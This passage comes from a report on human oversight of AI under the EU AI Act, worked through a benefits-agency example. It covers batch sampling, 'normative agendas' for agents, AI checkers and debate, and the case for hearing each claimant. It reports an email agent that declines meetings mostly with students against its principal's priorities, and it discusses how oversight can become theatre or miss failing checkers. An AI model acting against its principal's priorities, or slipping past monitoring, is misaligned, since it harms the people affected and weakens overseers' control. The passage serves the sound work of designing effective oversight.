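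Baum and Laux call this asynchronous oversight because it corrects future decisions rather than the one already made. They point out that the overseer can still prevent decisions that take effect only after the review.

Suppose the benefits agency holds each day's 360 decisions to reduce or reclaim benefits overnight, while a team re-examines 30 of them at random. If a faulty update has made one decision in ten wrong, the chance that the sample contains at least one wrong decision is:

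1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

The team would then almost certainly find the problem before any letters went out, provided it could recognise a wrong decision. If only one decision in 100 is wrong, the chance falls to about 26%, so on most days the team would release the batch without finding an error. Holding batches therefore protects claimants from sudden, widespread faults but not from rare errors.

Taking people off individual cases could also worsen the loss of skills discussed earlier. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) attributes that loss to AI doing the work that used to give people practice. The agency can reduce the risk by having handlers take turns on the sampling team and decide each sampled claim without seeing the recommendation.

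Article 14 permits aggregate monitoring if it matches the system's risks. But someone must be able to override an output "in any particular situation", so a claimant who complains must be able to reach an official with the power to change the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR may be a bigger obstacle to aggregate monitoring, because no person would take part in most of the decisions.

### Setting limits before an agent acts

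*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people do more of their oversight before an AI agent starts work. It gives the example of an agent that manages email for the head of a research group. The agent has a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as a full calendar or a minor topic, so checking the refusals one by one would not reveal a problem. But over a week it turns away mostly students, who tend to ask at short notice, even though the group head considers supervising them one of her main duties.

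They propose that she write a "normative agenda" for the agent, which has four kinds of content. A benefits agency could write one for an agent that investigates possible overpayments:

| Part of the agenda | Example for the benefits agency |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Find out whether the agency overpaid a claimant, not recover as much money as possible |
| Limits | The agent may read wage records but may not contact employers or send demands |
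| Considerations | A claimant who has not replied may be ill or unable to read the letter |
| Triggers for involving a person | Back pay, conflicting records, or a sudden rise in demands to one group |

The agent works within this agenda, and officials later inspect what it did and revise the agenda. If they notice that the agent has closed many claims from people who were in hospital, they can add a rule that nobody had thought to write down. Baum and colleagues expect the agenda to improve with each round, but claimants in the first round may be harmed before it does.

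An agent that mistakes back pay for undeclared wages will not report it as back pay, so a trigger that relies on that report will not fire. The agency should therefore use triggers that do not depend on the agent's judgement, such as any lump sum larger than a month's wages or any demand above €500.

Baum and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal could create an illusion of control, because an agency could keep an impressive agenda and regular inspection records without changing anything its agent does. They argue that their requirements make such "oversight theatre" easier to identify but do not prevent it. An inspector could start by asking which inspections had led to a change in the agenda and what the agent did differently afterwards.

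Baum and colleagues consider anticipatory oversight compatible with Article 14. Comparing records with the agenda helps officials monitor the agent, and an agenda written as reasons helps them interpret what it did. Baum and colleagues also argue that being able to revise the agenda supports the powers to override outputs and stop the system. This connection is weaker, because a revision changes future actions, while an overseer must be able to override a particular output now. An agenda can therefore add to the override and stop controls but cannot replace them. Baum and colleagues accept this, since they present anticipatory oversight as a complement to intervention.

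The agency would write the agenda as part of its duties as deployer. Baum and colleagues leave open whether doing so could count as a substantial modification, which would make the agency a provider as well. They would accept the use of such agents only if people can express the agenda as reasons, trace the agent's actions back to it and revise it quickly enough to matter. They think that current agents probably do not meet these conditions and that organisations should postpone high-risk uses until agents do.

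### Letting AI systems check outputs

AI systems can help overseers by choosing which cases people review or by helping people judge those cases. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested both. An AI fact-checker and people recruited online judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. The AI rated each sentence 50 times, and the researchers measured its confidence by how much its ratings agreed.

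| Who judged the sentences | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging the 280 least certain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing search results and quotations | 91.3% |

The AI made about 236 mistakes alone, 205 when people judged the sentences it was uncertain about, and 167 when those people also saw the evidence. Referring the 280 uncertain sentences to people helped because people judged 71.3% of them correctly, compared with 60.5% for the AI. This is more encouraging than Xu and colleagues' result, described earlier, in which a model's confidence did little to help decide when to ask a person.

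People relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict and confidence. Showing them only search results and quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. But as people gained practice, this evidence stopped helping, and the forms of help that steered them towards an answer made their judgements worse. A provider that tests its review screen only on new users could therefore choose a design that later worsens experienced handlers' judgements.

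A benefits agency might also gain less than the table suggests. The figures for people combine several raters' votes on each sentence, 5.5 on average in the first experiment. Individual raters were right only 75.1% of the time overall. Few agencies could afford five handlers per claim.

Court paperwork is closer to the work of a benefits office. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people checking whether cases meet the legal requirements for a default judgment, which a court may grant the plaintiff when the defendant never responds. With the assistant, reviewers worked faster and more accurately. The share of invalid cases they found rose or stayed the same for six of seven requirements. They relied on the assistant too much at times but still caught most of its mistakes. The study suggests that precise citations could especially help diligent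 court staff, which fits the earlier finding that people oversee a system better when they can check its claims themselves.

Another option is to have two AI systems argue opposite sides. In a benefits office, one could argue that the March payment was undeclared wages and the other that it was back pay. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested such debates with 507 people across several experiments on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Talking to a single AI adviser assigned to defend one answer did not help (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Combining several people's answers in a weighted vote gave the highest accuracy, 65.3%.

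These are real gains, but each question had only two answers, so guessing would have been right half the time. A repayment decision should not depend on a judge who is right 58% of the time. In a benefits office, a debate would be most useful for pointing the handler to the payslip that settles the question.

Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although this drop could be due to chance. Both models were still right far more often than the human judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found AI judges more accurate than people after debates (78.5% compared with 70.1%) when the models imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs about COVID-19. If accuracy were all that mattered, an agency would soon have reason to let AI systems judge the debates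 as well.

### Whether people still oversee the system

Article 14 requires that "natural persons" can effectively oversee a high-risk system. An AI checker that blocks wrong outputs by itself can make the system safer, but it cannot meet this requirement alone because it is not a natural person. Gaube and colleagues define oversight as a deliberate human activity that technology may support. By that definition, people oversee a system when a checker helps them find errors, but not when they merely receive its reports.

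It is harder to tell which of these is happening when the checker chooses what people see. In the earlier example, alerts sent 1,000 of 10,000 claims to handlers and left 20 errors among the other 9,000. If nobody looks at those 9,000, the handlers depend entirely on the checker and would not know if it stopped working.

The people overseeing the system can test the checker by reviewing a random sample of the claims it did not flag. In a sample of 500, they should find about one error if the checker left 20 errors overall, and about 11 if it failed and left 200. Finding 11 would give them good reason to investigate. They also need to be able to change what the checker looks for, and to stop the main system without the checker's approval. An agency that meets these conditions has a good argument that people still effectively oversee the system, even though most claims never reach them.

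The checker should also make different mistakes from the system it checks. Two products built on the same language model may both misread back pay, and their agreement would then be weak evidence that they are right. Even a good checker may not help people much. *Confirmation bias* concludes that it is difficult to help people judge the output of a system they know is usually right.

### The case for judging each claim in person

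The proposals so far treat oversight mainly as a way to reduce errors and harm. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) gives two other reasons for involving people. One is accountability, because a person can answer for a decision and bear legal consequences, while an AI system cannot. The other is empathy. In the paper's example, a teacher talks to a student with poor marks and learns that the student has a learning disability, an undiagnosed mental health problem or difficulties at home, such as caring for siblings. The teacher can then extend a deadline, whereas rigid rules would penalise the student for something they could not control.

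On this view, even perfect accuracy is not enough. If an agency demands €2,300 from a claimant without anyone listening to her first, she may feel treated as a number even if she owes the money. Corrêa and colleagues consider keeping people involved a political choice that societies may make even when they could automate the work. Article 14(2) does not mention dignity or autonomy, but one of its aims is to protect fundamental rights, and the first article of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects human dignity. An agency could therefore cite dignity as a reason for its oversight measures. Corrêa and colleagues find that the Act only partly supports these aims, in part because it specifies too little about how organisations should arrange oversight.

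Having a person judge each case can lead to many more wrong decisions. In the earlier example of a system with a 1% error rate, full review by handlers led to 248 wrong decisions in 10,000 instead of 100. Anyone who defends such review for the sake of dignity has to justify it to the additional 148 people who received a wrong decision about their income. Discretion can also be unfair, since a handler may feel more sympathy for claimants who resemble her. Green describes an old dilemma for officials who deal with the public and must treat everyone by the same rules while also responding to each person's circumstances.

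Critics also doubt that people get the human attention they are promised. Wilson and colleagues call it "humanwashing" when organisations say a system has a "human in the loop" to make it look good, without evidence that the person has any effect. They argue that the law can encourage this. The EU's proposed AI liability directive, now withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave organisations a reason to claim that one did. Green adds that nominal review lets vendors and agencies shift the blame for an algorithm's mistakes to junior staff.

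These criticisms apply most strongly to the kind of review that is easiest for agencies to provide. A handler who approves a demand in 20 seconds shows the claimant no empathy, and her signature mainly makes her someone to blame. The criticisms are much weaker when the handler phones the claimant and can change the decision. The dignity argument therefore supports a real hearing more than a signature on every recommendation. A hearing may also reduce accuracy only slightly, because the claimant can supply facts that the system did not have.

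Baum and colleagues' account of answerability helps with the problem of blame by distinguishing having to explain a decision from deserving blame for it. In their view, someone who had the chance to take precautions owes an explanation when harm occurs, even if they did nothing wrong. In a benefits office, that would usually be the managers who chose the system, set its limits and decided how many handlers to employ. The account covers a single person supervising an agent, and they say it needs more work before it can apply to an institution. But it suggests that the claimant should get her explanation from someone with real power over how the agency makes decisions.

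### What the agency's officials would do

The proposals would give the agency's officials different work, and would treat the mistaken €2,300 recommendation differently:

| Proposal | What the officials would do | What would happen to the €2,300 recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Proof before use | Run a trial, publish the results and wait for approval | The agency would not use the system if handlers missed too many errors in the trial |
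| Institutionalised distrust | Have independent staff review decisions and change auditors regularly | A second reviewer might find the payslip, and the claimant could appeal if not |
| Aggregate monitoring | Re-examine 30 decisions a day and compare error rates | It would probably go out, unless the sample revealed a problem with the batch |
| Anticipatory oversight | Write the agenda, decide the cases the agent hands over and inspect its record | A handler would see it because it exceeds €500 |
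| AI checking | Decide flagged claims, with links to the records | A handler would see it if the checker noticed the payslip |
| Judging each claim in person | Hear the claimant before making a decision | The claimant could explain the back pay |

The agency can combine these measures. With ten handlers, it has 60 hours a day for casework, just enough to spend ten minutes on each of 360 recommendations. After a successful trial, it could divide the same hours differently:

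- **Flagged claims:** handlers spend 20 minutes on each of the 90 claims that exceed a fixed limit or that the checker flags, which takes 30 hours.
- **Random sample:** they decide 18 of the other 270 claims from scratch, at 40 minutes each, which takes 12 hours.
- **Hearings:** the agency invites every claimant to call before a decision takes effect. If one in five does, 72 calls of 15 minutes take 18 hours.

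The flagged claims would get twice as much time as before, and the sample would help handlers keep their skills. But 252 claims a day would get no review unless the claimant called, and people who are ill, afraid of the agency or unable to speak the language are less likely to call. The agency could have handlers phone claimants it has reason to think are vulnerable, though this would leave less time for their other work.

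This arrangement could satisfy Article 14 if tests showed that it worked. It would not automatically satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR, because many claimants would get decisions made without human involvement, even if they were invited to call. The agency would need a law that authorised these automated decisions and protected the claimants. Without one, a handler would have to genuinely decide each of the 252 claims, which would require more staff or fewer claims.
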